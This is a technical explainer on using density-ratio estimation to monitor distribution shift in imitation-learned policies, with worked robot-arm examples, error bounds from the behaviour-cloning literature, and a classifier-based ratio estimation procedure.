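# Density-ratio estimation for detecting distribution shift in deployed imitation-learned policies

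## Why does a policy trained on demonstrations meet states its demonstrators did not?

Density-ratio estimation uses samples from two collections of data to estimate how much more common each kind of example is in one than in the other. It can be used to monitor machines that learned a task by imitation, from recordings of someone else doing it. One collection then holds the situations the demonstrators met, and the other holds the situations the machine meets when it works alone. A mismatch between the two is a form of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. A high ratio marks a situation that is much more common for the machine than it was for the demonstrators, so the ratio could serve as a warning signal. Adversarial imitation learning methods use the same ratio in training, where they reward a machine for behaviour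 that a classifier cannot tell from the demonstrations.

### A robot arm and a peg

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a part with a hole in it and lower it over an upright peg. The *state* at each time step consists of the arm's joint angles, the position of the part in the gripper, and the position of the peg. Cameras and joint sensors supply an *observation* of that state, and the controller responds with an *action*, such as a small movement of the gripper. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to success or a time limit. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions or to probability distributions over actions. Much of the theoretical literature assumes that the observation reveals the whole state and uses "state" for both.

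Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get such a policy. A person steers the arm through the task a few hundred times while a computer stores each observation with the action the person took. Training then splits the episodes into separate pairs of observation and action, ignoring their order, and adjusts the network until it predicts the person's actions well. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure used to train a network to label photographs.

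Behavioral cloning works up to a point. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained cloned policies on several simulated tasks, including Robomimic Square, in which an arm fits a square nut over a peg. A policy that chose one action at a time succeeded in 69.0% of episodes. A policy that used action chunking, predicting and carrying out short sequences of actions, succeeded in 85.4%. Both learned from proficient human operators, and the task and simulator were the same in training and testing, yet the policies still failed in 31.0% and 14.6% of episodes.

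### State distributions and the density ratio

A good part of the explanation lies in where the policy goes. Count how often each state occurs while a policy acts, divide by the total number of steps, and the result is that policy's *state distribution*. (Formally, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take the distribution of states at each of the T steps of an episode and average the T distributions.) Write d_demo for the demonstrators' state distribution and d_dep for that of the deployed policy. The density ratio of a state s is

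r(s) = d_dep(s) / d_demo(s).

Suppose the part sits tilted on the rim of the peg in 0.5% of the demonstrated steps and 4% of the deployed ones. Then r = 8 for that state, so the policy spends eight times as large a share of its time there as the demonstrators did. Where r = 1, the two visit the state equally often. An infinite r means the policy reaches a state the demonstrators never visited, perhaps with the part lying on the floor. Values below 1 mark states the policy visits less often than the demonstrators did, such as the part fully seated on the peg. Because each distribution sums to one, a policy that spends a larger share of its time in some states must spend a smaller share in others.

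Counting like this works only when there are a few distinct states. Two camera images almost never match pixel for pixel, so for real sensors d_demo and d_dep are probability densities that we can't tabulate, and we have to estimate r from samples.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies imitation problems partly by whether r stays finite. If the demonstrators visit every state with at least some small probability, r has an upper limit, and the recordings contain a few examples of how to recover from trouble. For this case, the paper proves an error bound that scales with the limit. If there are states the demonstrators never visit, r has no upper limit, and the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from those states. Skilled demonstrators can make this worse, because an operator who never tilts the part leaves no record of how to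 straighten it.

### How small errors compound

The cloned policy begins its episode in a state much like those in the recordings. It moves the gripper two millimetres too far to the left. The next image shows the part slightly off centre, which few demonstrations do. The network's prediction is less reliable there, so another error is more likely than the first was. The part touches the rim and tilts. Nothing in the training data closely resembles the images now, and the predicted action may be almost anything. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, call this the compounding error problem, in which the deviation in execution can be far larger than the error on the demonstrations, typically by a factor that depends on the length of the task.

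A policy's first departure from the demonstrated states can have a systematic cause. Lazzati and colleagues traced one such departure in a simulated drawer-opening task. Around step 80, the human operator has reached the handle and pauses for several steps before pulling. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that receives only the current observation cannot tell how long it has waited, and it assigns some probability to waiting and the rest to moving. When the policy acted on its own, it left the demonstrators' path at this point and reached unfamiliar states. Spencer and colleagues describe a similar problem in a cloned driving policy. In the recordings, a braking car nearly always keeps braking, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. Once the policy brakes by mistake, that action becomes an input to its next decision, and it keeps braking.

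*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much this can raise a policy's cost. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Then the policy's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. The idea is that the policy stays on the demonstrator's path until its first disagreement, so ε applies until then, and the chance of any disagreement within T steps is at most Tε. A disagreement adds at most T to the total cost, even if every later step has a cost of 1. Multiplying the two gives T²ε.

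With invented values of T = 200 and ε = 0.001 for the peg task, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 40 out of a possible 200. Two hundred unconnected predictions with the same error rate would produce 0.2 mistakes on average. At ε = 0.005 the bound reaches the maximum of 200, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The quadratic growth can actually occur, as in an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite. A model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but must then predict from its own previous output. His formula gives about 18 expected mistakes for the same T and ε.

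It matters whose states are used to measure ε, and the literature is inconsistent about this. Spencer and colleagues reprint the theorem with ε measured under the learner's own state distribution, whereas Ross and colleagues, who attribute the theorem to Ross and Bagnell, use the demonstrators' distribution. A developer can measure ε on the demonstrators' states from held-out recordings before the arm has ever moved by itself, and this second version of the theorem shows how little a low ε guarantees. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the same point geometrically: a close fit to the demonstrations certifies the policy only near the demonstrated trajectories.

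To measure ε on the learner's states, someone has to run the policy and ask a demonstrator what they would have done in each state it reached. With ε measured this way, Ross and colleagues prove a separate bound of uTε on the extra cost, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a person can straighten a tilted part in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the part drops into the machinery, u may be close to T, which makes the bound roughly quadratic in T again. Their training method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), makes use of this result by repeatedly collecting the demonstrator's answers on states that the learner visits, but it needs a demonstrator on call, which many projects do not have.

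Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the worst-case bound grows linearly, rather than quadratically, with episode length when four conditions hold: the demonstrator is deterministic, the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, the same network serves every time step, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy according to how improbable it made the demonstrated action. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, once rewards were on a common scale, longer episodes did not widen the gap between the policy and the demonstrator.

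For robot arms, the classical ε may be close to 1 even when the imitation is good, because it counts exact disagreements and two real-valued motor commands are almost never exactly equal. Simchowitz and colleagues instead measure the distance between the commands. They construct control problems in which the execution error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system damps out disturbances when left alone. More elaborate policies, including those with action chunking, can avoid this exponential growth, and so can demonstrations that spread widely enough over the states. Lazzati and colleagues add that when the actions are target positions, which the arm more or less reaches within a step, the error grows only with roughly the square of the length.

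These results don't determine how far a particular arm will drift, which seems to depend a good deal on the amount of data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examined how success depends on the number of actions a policy takes between observations. Compounding errors contributed significantly to that relationship only at the smallest data scale, 100 demonstrations. A larger factor was whether the demonstrator's behaviour depended on more than the current state, as with the pause at the drawer.

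### Drift from the policy, shift from the world

In every case so far, the environment stayed the same and the policy's own errors changed the states it visited. This is *policy-induced drift*. The visited states can also change because the environment does, which is *environment shift*. For example, someone knocks the camera, a new batch of parts is more slippery, the morning shift works by daylight, or the factory adds a second type of peg. For cloned driving policies, the standard example is an unfamiliar road scene. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) introduces a set of simulated driving tasks built around such scenes.

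Both causes change d_dep, so the density ratio alone can't show which one is responsible. If r = 8 for tilted parts, the policy may handle them poorly near the rim, or the gripper pads may have worn smooth. More demonstrations of recovery would help with poor handling, but worn pads need a mechanical repair. The causes can also combine, as when a slightly slippery part produces a small first error that then compounds.

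Authors disagree about whether policy-induced drift deserves the word "shift". Spencer and colleagues call it feedback-driven covariate shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term for a change in the process that generates the data. They list five components of that process:

- the distribution of starting states;
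- the mechanism that turns states into observations;
- the implementation of the policy, which changes if, for example, engineers compress the network to fit a smaller chip;
- the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions;
- the mechanism that assigns rewards.

Under this definition, a shift requires a change in at least one of these factors, and the gap between the states a dataset covers and the states the learned policy visits is a consequence of learning. A density ratio far from 1 therefore doesn't prove a shift, because it may only reflect the policy's ordinary errors.

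A ratio of 1 also does not prove that nothing has changed. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. Later, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera is mirrored, so the image "left" still appears 70% of the time. A monitor that compares only these first images would find r = 1 throughout, although two components have changed, and the change may show only when the agent moves. A change in what counts as success would be even harder to detect, because a fixed policy that takes no reward as input keeps visiting the same states. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to identify the changed component from observed data.

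Language models also meet states their demonstrators did not. Fine-tuning a model on written demonstrations clones a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model continues correct text during training but continues its own text in use, as *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) explains. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) classes this mismatch as covariate shift. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the T²ε argument to agents that operate websites and were trained on a stronger model's recordings. Most evidence about monitoring cloned policies, though, comes from robots.

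## What does the covariate-shift assumption let a monitor conclude?

A developer can find that the density ratio is 8 for a tilted part by comparing two collections of states, without any information about actions. To work out how many more mistakes the arm makes, the developer also needs an assumption about the right action in each state.

The *covariate-shift assumption* is that inputs change in frequency while the correct response to each input stays the same. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) write this for an input X and a response Y as P_train(Y | X = x) = P_test(Y | X = x) for every x, while P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X). For a policy, X is the state and Y is the action the demonstrator would take in that state. Under the assumption, a tilted part needs the same corrective movement whether it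 appears in one step out of 200 or one out of 25.

### From a ratio to an error rate

Let loss(s) be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in state s. Its average over the deployed states is

E_dep[loss] = Σ d_dep(s) · loss(s).

Multiplying and dividing each term by d_demo(s) gives

E_dep[loss] = Σ d_demo(s) · (d_dep(s) / d_demo(s)) · loss(s) = E_demo[r · loss].

(For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum.) The right-hand side is an average over demonstrated states, where the correct actions are recorded. A developer can hold out some demonstrations from training, measure the policy's loss on them, and weight each loss by r to estimate the error rate in deployment without labeling any deployed states.

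The covariate-shift assumption requires loss(s) to be the same function on both sides of the formula. If the right action in a state changes, so does the loss there. The policy has to stay the same too, so the old losses no longer apply once engineers compress the network. The demonstrators must also have visited every state the policy visits, at least occasionally, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

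Here is an example with invented figures for the peg task:

| States | Share of demonstrated steps | Share of deployed steps | r | Action error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 60% | 0.63 | 0.5% |
| Off-track | 5% | 40% | 8 | 10% |

On held-out demonstrations, the policy's error is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.975%. Weighting by r gives 0.95 × 0.63 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 8 × 10% = 4.3%. The policy has not become worse in any state, but its error rate is more than four times as high because it spends 40% of its time, up from 5%, in the states where its error is 10%.

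The calculation treats all off-track states as alike. If the demonstrators' off-track states were slight tilts and the policy's are severe ones, 10% is probably too low. Dividing the states more finely would correct this, but severe tilts may be so rare in the recordings that the estimate depends on a handful of examples, each with a huge weight, and is therefore very noisy.

### How large can the ratio get?

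How much a developer can conclude depends on the largest value of r and on whether the policy's network can represent the demonstrator's behaviour. If it can, the problem is *realizable*. Spencer and colleagues use these two properties to define three regimes.

In the easy, or realizable, regime, the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, so with enough data the error ε on demonstrated states falls to zero and the learned policy never leaves the demonstrator's path. In the "Goldilocks" regime, the network cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, so some error remains, but r never exceeds a finite bound C. In the hard regime, the network cannot represent the policy and r is unbounded.

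Non-realizable problems seem common in practice. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that demonstrators often work with richer representations than the learner has. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error irreducible because neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it.

For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues bound the policy's extra cost with the reweighting identity. Over a whole episode, the extra cost equals the sum of what each of the policy's actions would add if the demonstrator took over immediately afterwards. An action that matches the demonstrator's adds nothing, and any other action adds at most u. The expected addition per step is therefore at most u times the error rate in deployment. By the identity, that error rate is E_demo[r · loss], which is at most Cε when r never exceeds C. Over T steps this comes to TCuε.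 Ross and Bagnell's bound of T²ε holds as well, so

extra cost ≤ min(TCuε, T²ε).

With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the policy's total cost over the episode exceeds the demonstrator's by at most 2 if C = 2, and by at most 10 if C = 10. If C = 200, the first term is 200, so the second term, 100, sets the bound. The total cost of a 100-step episode can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. With these values, a limit on r is useful only if it is below 100.

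C also leaves out how the ratio varies across states. In the example above, C = 8 and ε = 0.975%, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 7.8%, while the full weighting gives 4.3%. The bound is looser because it weights every mistake as if it happened in an off-track state.

In the hard regime, where the policy reaches states that no demonstration covers, the identity gives only part of the policy's error rate. Suppose the deployed arm spends 60% of its time in familiar states, 35% in off-track ones, and 5% with the part on the floor, which no recording shows. From the weighted demonstrations, we can estimate that familiar states contribute 0.3% to the overall error rate and off-track states 3.5%, for a total of 3.8%. The error rate with the part on the floor could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 3.8% and 8.8%. A developer can still use such a range when the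 unseen share is small.

### ALICE: the same weights used in training

Spencer and colleagues introduced these regimes to improve training. Behaviour cloning minimises the average error over demonstrated states, so a network that cannot get everything right does best where the demonstrators spent most of their time. ALICE ("Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts") is a family of methods that adjust for the difference between those states and the ones the policy will meet. The simplest multiplies the loss on each demonstration by an estimate of r, so that a mistake counts in proportion to how often the policy will meet that state.

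There is a circularity here, because r depends on the policy and the policy depends on the weights. ALICE handles it by repetition:

1. Run the current policy in a simulator and collect the states it visits.
2. Estimate r from those states and the demonstrations.
3. Add the reweighted losses to the ones from earlier rounds, train a new policy on all of them, and start again.

No one has to query the demonstrators again, but someone has to build a faithful simulator. Monitoring is easier in this respect because the policy is fixed and the deployment log already contains the states it visits.

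Spencer and colleagues prove that this method's extra cost is at most Tu(ε + γ), where γ is the average error in the estimates of r. The bound grows linearly with T and does not contain C, but ε is now the reweighted error, which would be 4.3% in the example rather than 0.975%. The theorem as printed also has a gap, because γ averages signed errors, which can cancel, while the proof requires absolute errors. A more elaborate variant compares the next states that two actions lead to, instead of the actions themselves. Its bound is T(ε + uγ), so u, the difficulty of recovering from a mistake, multiplies only the ratio error γ.

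Because estimates of r are imperfect, Spencer and colleagues often raise them to a power between 0 and 1, which they choose by validation. With a power of 0.5, a ratio of 8 becomes 2.8. This makes the weights less extreme, but the weighted average no longer equals the deployed error rate.

The paper gives no scores for ALICE, only for plain behaviour cloning, which is ALICE's starting point. It tests cloning on standard simulated control tasks with 25 demonstrated episodes each. A cloned two-legged walker scored 5,349 against the demonstrator's 5,496, and a cloned one-legged hopper scored 3,258 against 3,554. Cloning did worst on a four-legged robot, with 3,353 against 4,186, though scores there varied widely between runs. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks all belong to the easy regime and leave ALICE almost no room to improve. That may well be right, but it means the paper's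 case for ALICE is theoretical. They describe their view that the Goldilocks regime is common in the real world as speculation. According to an appendix, the gap between ALICE's performance and the demonstrator's can also grow like T²ε when recovering from a mistake takes several steps.

### Recordings that misstate where the demonstrators went

So far, d_demo has meant both the distribution of states the demonstrators visited and the distribution of states in the recordings, but these can differ. Seo and colleagues give the examples of cameras that record at different rates in different rooms and a sensor that often breaks down in summer. The recorded actions are still the demonstrators' own, so the covariate-shift assumption holds, but the recordings overrepresent some states and underrepresent others.

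A three-state example in their appendix shows how misleading the measured error can then be. Suppose, for illustration, that an episode has 100 steps, each worth one point. The cloned policy gets the first step wrong with probability 0.1. If it does, it gets every later step wrong, so it loses 10 points on average. The starting state should make up 1% of the data. If it makes up only 0.01%, the measured error is 0.001%, and T²ε suggests a loss of at most 0.1 points, a hundredth of the true average loss.

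DrilDICE searches for the reweighting of the data that makes the policy's error largest, and trains the policy to do well under it. Without restrictions, this would put all the weight on a single bad state. DrilDICE therefore restricts the search to weightings that stay close to the data and that some policy could produce, meaning the visits to each state must match the arrivals there.

Seo and colleagues tested an agent that crosses a grid of four rooms, raising the third room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%. The cloned policy then chose correctly in 26 of that room's 27 states but remained weaker elsewhere. In the worst quarter of each policy's episodes, the cloned policy averaged 55 and DrilDICE averaged 80, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the demonstrator 100. On simulated hopping, walking and running robots, DrilDICE had the highest mean score in 17 of 18 tests with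 rebalanced data. But when the data came mostly from late in the episodes, the running robot scored 5.7 with DrilDICE and 2.4 with plain cloning, so both policies were nearly useless.

This kind of bias also affects a monitor. If a policy crosses the four rooms exactly as the demonstrator did, its ratio r against the rebalanced data is 0.089 / 0.40 = 0.22 in the third room and about 1.5 in the other three combined. The policy would appear to have drifted on its first day, so the developer can't read r as a change in behaviour. The error estimate is still valid, because the reweighting identity holds for any data distribution in the denominator, provided that the recorded actions are correct and the data cover the deployed states.

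### When the right action changes

Policy-induced drift satisfies the covariate-shift assumption almost automatically if the policy observes everything relevant, since the demonstrator would still act the same way in each state. Environment shift often violates it. After someone knocks the camera, an image that used to mean "part centred" may mean "part a centimetre to the left", which requires a different movement. Worn gripper pads may require a firmer grip on a part in the same position. If the task changes so that parts must be placed the other way up, the states may all look familiar while many of the old actions are wrong.

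Suppose a change like this raises the policy's error in familiar states from 0.5% to 20%, while the mix of familiar and off-track states stays at 60/40. The true error rate is now 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%. The reweighting identity still gives 4.3%, because neither r nor the recorded actions have changed. More data on the deployed states would not help, because someone has to supply correct actions for at least some of them. If a demonstrator reviewed 200 familiar states from the log, they would disagree with the policy on about one at an error rate of 0.5% and about forty at 20%.

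### Copying the previous action

The assumption is harder to judge when a policy's input includes traces of its own past actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly, while a policy trained with the dashboard masked out drives well despite having less information. De Haan and colleagues call the first policy's error *causal misidentification*, because the policy treats an effect of braking as a cause.

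To test this, they added the previous action to the input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the held-out error and the score. They also cite results by Wang and colleagues from a driving game, where a policy that received its past positions predicted the demonstrators' actions better than one that did not, but averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. Both collision counts varied widely.

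The proposed remedy is to train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then find the subset the demonstrator actually used, either by running the candidate policies or by asking the demonstrator about selected states. In the two control tasks, tens of trial episodes were enough.

Spencer and colleagues attribute the problem to ordinary covariate shift and reject the causal diagnosis. In statistics, a confounder is a hidden common cause, but the supposed confounder here is the previous state and action, which are both recorded. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, likewise describes the demonstrator's inputs in this setting as fully observed. On Spencer and colleagues' account, plain cloning would learn the right rule from unlimited data covering every combination of inputs. With limited data or a limited network, some errors remain, concentrated in combinations that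 are rare in the demonstrations but common in deployment.

The experimental evidence for this view is mixed. Spencer and colleagues report that cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated de Haan and colleagues' experiments with stronger optimisation and different networks. In their own tests, adding the previous action did no harm in one of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, where a car has to climb a hill. But it lowered the two-legged walker's average from 5,349 to 4,451, with a large spread between runs.

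The dispute is partly about terminology, since de Haan and colleagues themselves present causal misidentification as an effect of distribution shift. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) takes the same position. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats copying the previous action as a common special case of causal confusion, and tries to fix it without new interaction with the environment.

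The covariate-shift account is more useful for monitoring because it implies that the density ratio can reveal the problem. Suppose "just braked, road clear" makes up 0.1% of demonstrated steps, and the policy wrongly keeps braking in 90% of them. This adds only 0.09 percentage points to the held-out error. If the deployed car gets stuck and spends 30% of its time in that situation, r is 300 and the same mistake adds 27 points to the deployment error. To detect the shift, the developer has to compare everything the policy receives, including the previous action, because comparing camera images alone could easily miss it.

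### Information that the recordings leave out

Spencer and colleagues concede that their argument fails if the demonstrator used information missing from the recordings, in which case no amount of data would be enough. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes variables that only the demonstrator sees from noise that neither the demonstrator nor the imitator sees. For example, the operator of the arm might feel through the controls that a part is jamming, while the computer stores only images. A vibrating bench could cause hidden noise by jolting the part and the operator's hand together, so that the recordings pair certain positions with movements the operator didn't intend. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes such noise as causing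 spurious correlations in the demonstrations.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* why having a policy use its history to make up for missing information can backfire. They study a game with five levers, one of which is correct throughout an episode. The demonstrator knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner sees only the past pulls and some unreliable feedback.

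Suppose the demonstrator pulls the correct lever 90% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 40% of the time. A recorded episode begins with a pull of lever 3 and negative feedback. By Bayes' rule, lever 3 is still correct with probability 0.86, because the demonstrator probably had a good reason to choose it. In deployment, the learner has to pick its first lever at random, so after the same pull and feedback, lever 3 is correct with probability only 0.14. The best next action after the same history therefore differs between the recordings and deployment, although the environment has not changed. Swamy and colleagues describe the consequences as covariate shift, but the formal assumption fails here, and weighting recorded histories by r would still estimate the error against actions that are wrong in deployment.

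In simulations by Swamy and colleagues, a learner that treated its own pulls as the demonstrator's sometimes repeated its first random choice for 2,000 steps, ignoring all the feedback, and succeeded in one episode out of five. Small changes in the feedback noise determined whether it did this or matched the demonstrator. It matched the demonstrator over a wider range of noise when the demonstrator made more mistakes, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to a lower maximum density ratio. Learners that accounted for having chosen the pulls themselves matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback carried any information. The problem also appeared in a simulated running task in which only the demonstrator knew the target speed. A cloned policy that received the last five time steps scored lower than one that received only the current step.

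Hidden variables can also change in frequency between recording and deployment. Suppose parts for customer A belong in the left bin and parts for customer B in the right, but the recordings omit the work orders that identify the customer. During recording, 80% of the orders came from A, so 80% of the parts went left. In deployment, 80% come from B. If the policy reads the orders but sends B's parts left and A's right, it reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly, so the density ratio is 1 throughout even though every part is in the wrong bin.

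*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak et al., 2021) proves that recordings cannot in general rule out such a reversal when the hidden variable affects what counts as success but not how the world responds to actions. The same data can fit both the best possible policy and the worst. If the hidden variable does not affect success, and every value it takes in deployment also occurred during recording, then any deterministic policy that reproduces the demonstrators' frequencies of states and actions is optimal.

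## How does a classifier estimate a density ratio?

The examples so far assumed that r is known. In practice, a developer has only n_demo states from the demonstrations and n_dep states from the deployment log. One way to estimate r is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of states apart. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) traces this method to a 1998 paper by Qin.

### From Bayes' rule to the ratio

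Label each deployed state 1 and each demonstrated state 0, and put them all into one pool. Then draw a state s from the pool without looking at its label, and let p(s) be the probability that the label is 1. By Bayes' rule,

p(s) = n_dep · d_dep(s) / (n_dep · d_dep(s) + n_demo · d_demo(s)).

This is the expected number of deployed copies of s divided by the expected number of all copies. The probability of label 0 has the same denominator, which therefore cancels in the odds:

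p(s) / (1 − p(s)) = (n_dep / n_demo) · r(s).

Rearranging gives

r(s) = (n_demo / n_dep) · p(s) / (1 − p(s)).

The tilted part made up 0.5% of the demonstrated steps and 4% of the deployed ones. In a pool of 10,000 demonstrated and 1,000 deployed steps, it appears 50 times with label 0 and 40 times with label 1. So p = 40/90 ≈ 0.44, and the odds are 40/50 = 0.8. Multiplying by 10, the ratio of demonstrated to deployed steps in the pool, gives r = 8.

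Tasche also proves the result for continuous states, provided the demonstrators visit every state the policy visits. The proof also shows that a developer can over- or under-sample either collection without changing the ratio. If the developer keeps only 1,000 of the demonstrated steps, about 5 of them will show a tilted part. The odds then become 40/5 = 8, and the correction factor is 1. The estimate is noisier, though, because it is based on 5 demonstrated examples of a tilted part instead of 50.

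Neural classifiers usually compute the logarithm of the odds, called the *logit*, before they convert it to a probability. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, state the result in this form, which with deployed states labelled 1 reads

logit(s) = log(n_dep / n_demo) + log r(s).

With collections of equal size, the logit is itself the log density ratio.

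The ratio is easy to invert by mistake. Arenz and Neumann put the demonstrator in the numerator, which reverses the sign of the log ratio, and the formula printed in *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) has the odds inverted. A developer can check the direction by computing r for a state that is clearly more common in deployment, where r must be above 1.

### Why cross-entropy finds the right probability

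Camera images almost never repeat, so a network has to generalise from similar ones, and its output q(s) is an estimate of p(s). Training should therefore use a loss that is lowest when q = p.

Cross-entropy is such a loss. It charges −log q for a state with label 1 and −log(1 − q) for a state with label 0. Where a share p of the labels are 1, the average charge is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

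The derivative of the average loss with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q < p and positive when q > p. The average loss therefore has a single minimum, at q = p.

Statisticians call a loss *strictly proper* if the true probability p is the only output q that minimises its average. Squared error is strictly proper too, since the derivative of its average is 2(q − p), which is zero only at q = p. Absolute error is not strictly proper, because its average, p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, is a straight line in q with its minimum at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. For the tilted part, with p = 0.44, a classifier trained on absolute error would output 0, and the developer would estimate r as 0 instead of 8.

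With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, every strictly proper loss leads to the same r, but with limited data, the losses differ in how heavily they penalise different errors. *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation* (Menon and Ong, 2016) makes this precise by showing that training with essentially any loss for class probabilities minimises a *Bregman divergence* between the true ratio and the estimate.

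To define a Bregman divergence, choose a strictly convex function F, meaning one whose graph curves upwards everywhere. The divergence between a true ratio r and an estimate r̂ is

F(r) − F(r̂) − F′(r̂)(r − r̂).

The divergence is the height of the curve F at r above its tangent line at r̂. Because F is strictly convex, it lies above this tangent everywhere except at r̂, so the divergence is positive unless r̂ = r. Averaging the divergence over the demonstrated states gives the total error. With F(t) = t²/2, for example, the divergence is half the squared error.

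Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori had already used Bregman divergences to bring logistic regression and several other ratio estimators into one framework. Hines and Miles (2026), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, extend the framework to a wider class of weighting functions and work out F for each of the common losses. For cross-entropy with equally weighted classes, it is

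F(t) = t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t).

The second derivative of F determines how heavily the loss penalises errors near a given ratio. For cross-entropy it is 1/(t(1 + t)), which equals 1/2 at t = 1 and 1/72 at t = 8. The same small error, say 0.1, therefore adds about 36 times as much to the loss where r = 1 as where r = 8.

For percentage errors, though, the penalty is larger at high ratios, which matter most for a monitor. A 10% error is eight times larger in absolute terms at r = 8 than at r = 1, and its cross-entropy penalty is about 1.8 times as large. This weighting seems adequate for an alarm based on log ratios. It is less suitable for the weighted error rate E_demo[r · loss], where a 10% error in a large weight distorts the estimate much more than a 10% error in a small one.

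A developer can also decide which estimation errors matter and derive a loss from that choice. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) characterises the strictly proper losses that correspond to any chosen Bregman divergence and gives a recipe for constructing a convex one.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the state is a single number x, the sideways distance in millimetres between the part and the peg. The demonstrators' values of x follow N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The deployed policy pulls slightly to the right, so its values follow N(0.5,1). The two curves have the same height factor, which cancels, and

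log r(x) = −(x − 0.5)²/2 + x²/2 = 0.5x − 0.125.

At x = 2 the log ratio is 0.875, so r is about 2.4. The ratio is 1 at x = 0.25, halfway between the two means.

Now suppose the pool contains ten demonstrated states for every deployed one. At x = 2 the odds are 2.4/10 = 0.24, and the ideal classifier outputs 0.24/1.24, or about 0.19. A developer who forgets to correct for class size would take the odds as the density ratio and conclude that the policy visits this position about a quarter as often as the demonstrators, when it actually visits 2.4 times as often.

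Logistic regression, which models the logit as a linear function of x, can represent the answer exactly, with slope 0.5 and intercept −0.125 − log 10 = −2.43. The output stays below 0.5 until x reaches about 4.9, so with the usual cut-off of 0.5 the classifier would assign practically every state to the demonstrations. It would be right 91% of the time, the same as a rule that ignores x. The full ratio can still be recovered from the classifier's probabilities, so a developer should not judge a ratio estimator by its classification accuracy.

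### The procedure

1. Convert both collections to the same format. If image size, compression or frame rate differs, the classifier can separate the collections by format alone.
2. Split each collection into training, calibration and test parts, keeping episodes whole. Neighbouring steps of an episode are nearly identical, so a split by steps would put near-copies of the training data into the test part.
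3. Label deployed states 1 and demonstrated states 0, and train a classifier on the training part with a strictly proper loss. Hold back some of that part to decide when to stop, as Hines and Miles do with a fifth of theirs.
4. Calibrate the classifier on the calibration part. Among states with an output near 0.2, about 20% should be deployed ones. If the share is different, fit a correction, such as a logistic regression that predicts the label from the classifier's logit.
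5. Convert the corrected probabilities to odds and multiply by n_demo/n_dep, using the numbers of states in the calibration part. If the calibration weighted the two classes equally, the factor is 1.
6. Average the estimated ratio over the demonstrated states in the test part. The result should be close to 1.

Calibration is necessary because a small error in the probability can cause a large error in the ratio. In the example, if the classifier outputs 0.25 instead of 0.19 at x = 2, the estimate of r rises from 2.4 to 3.3.

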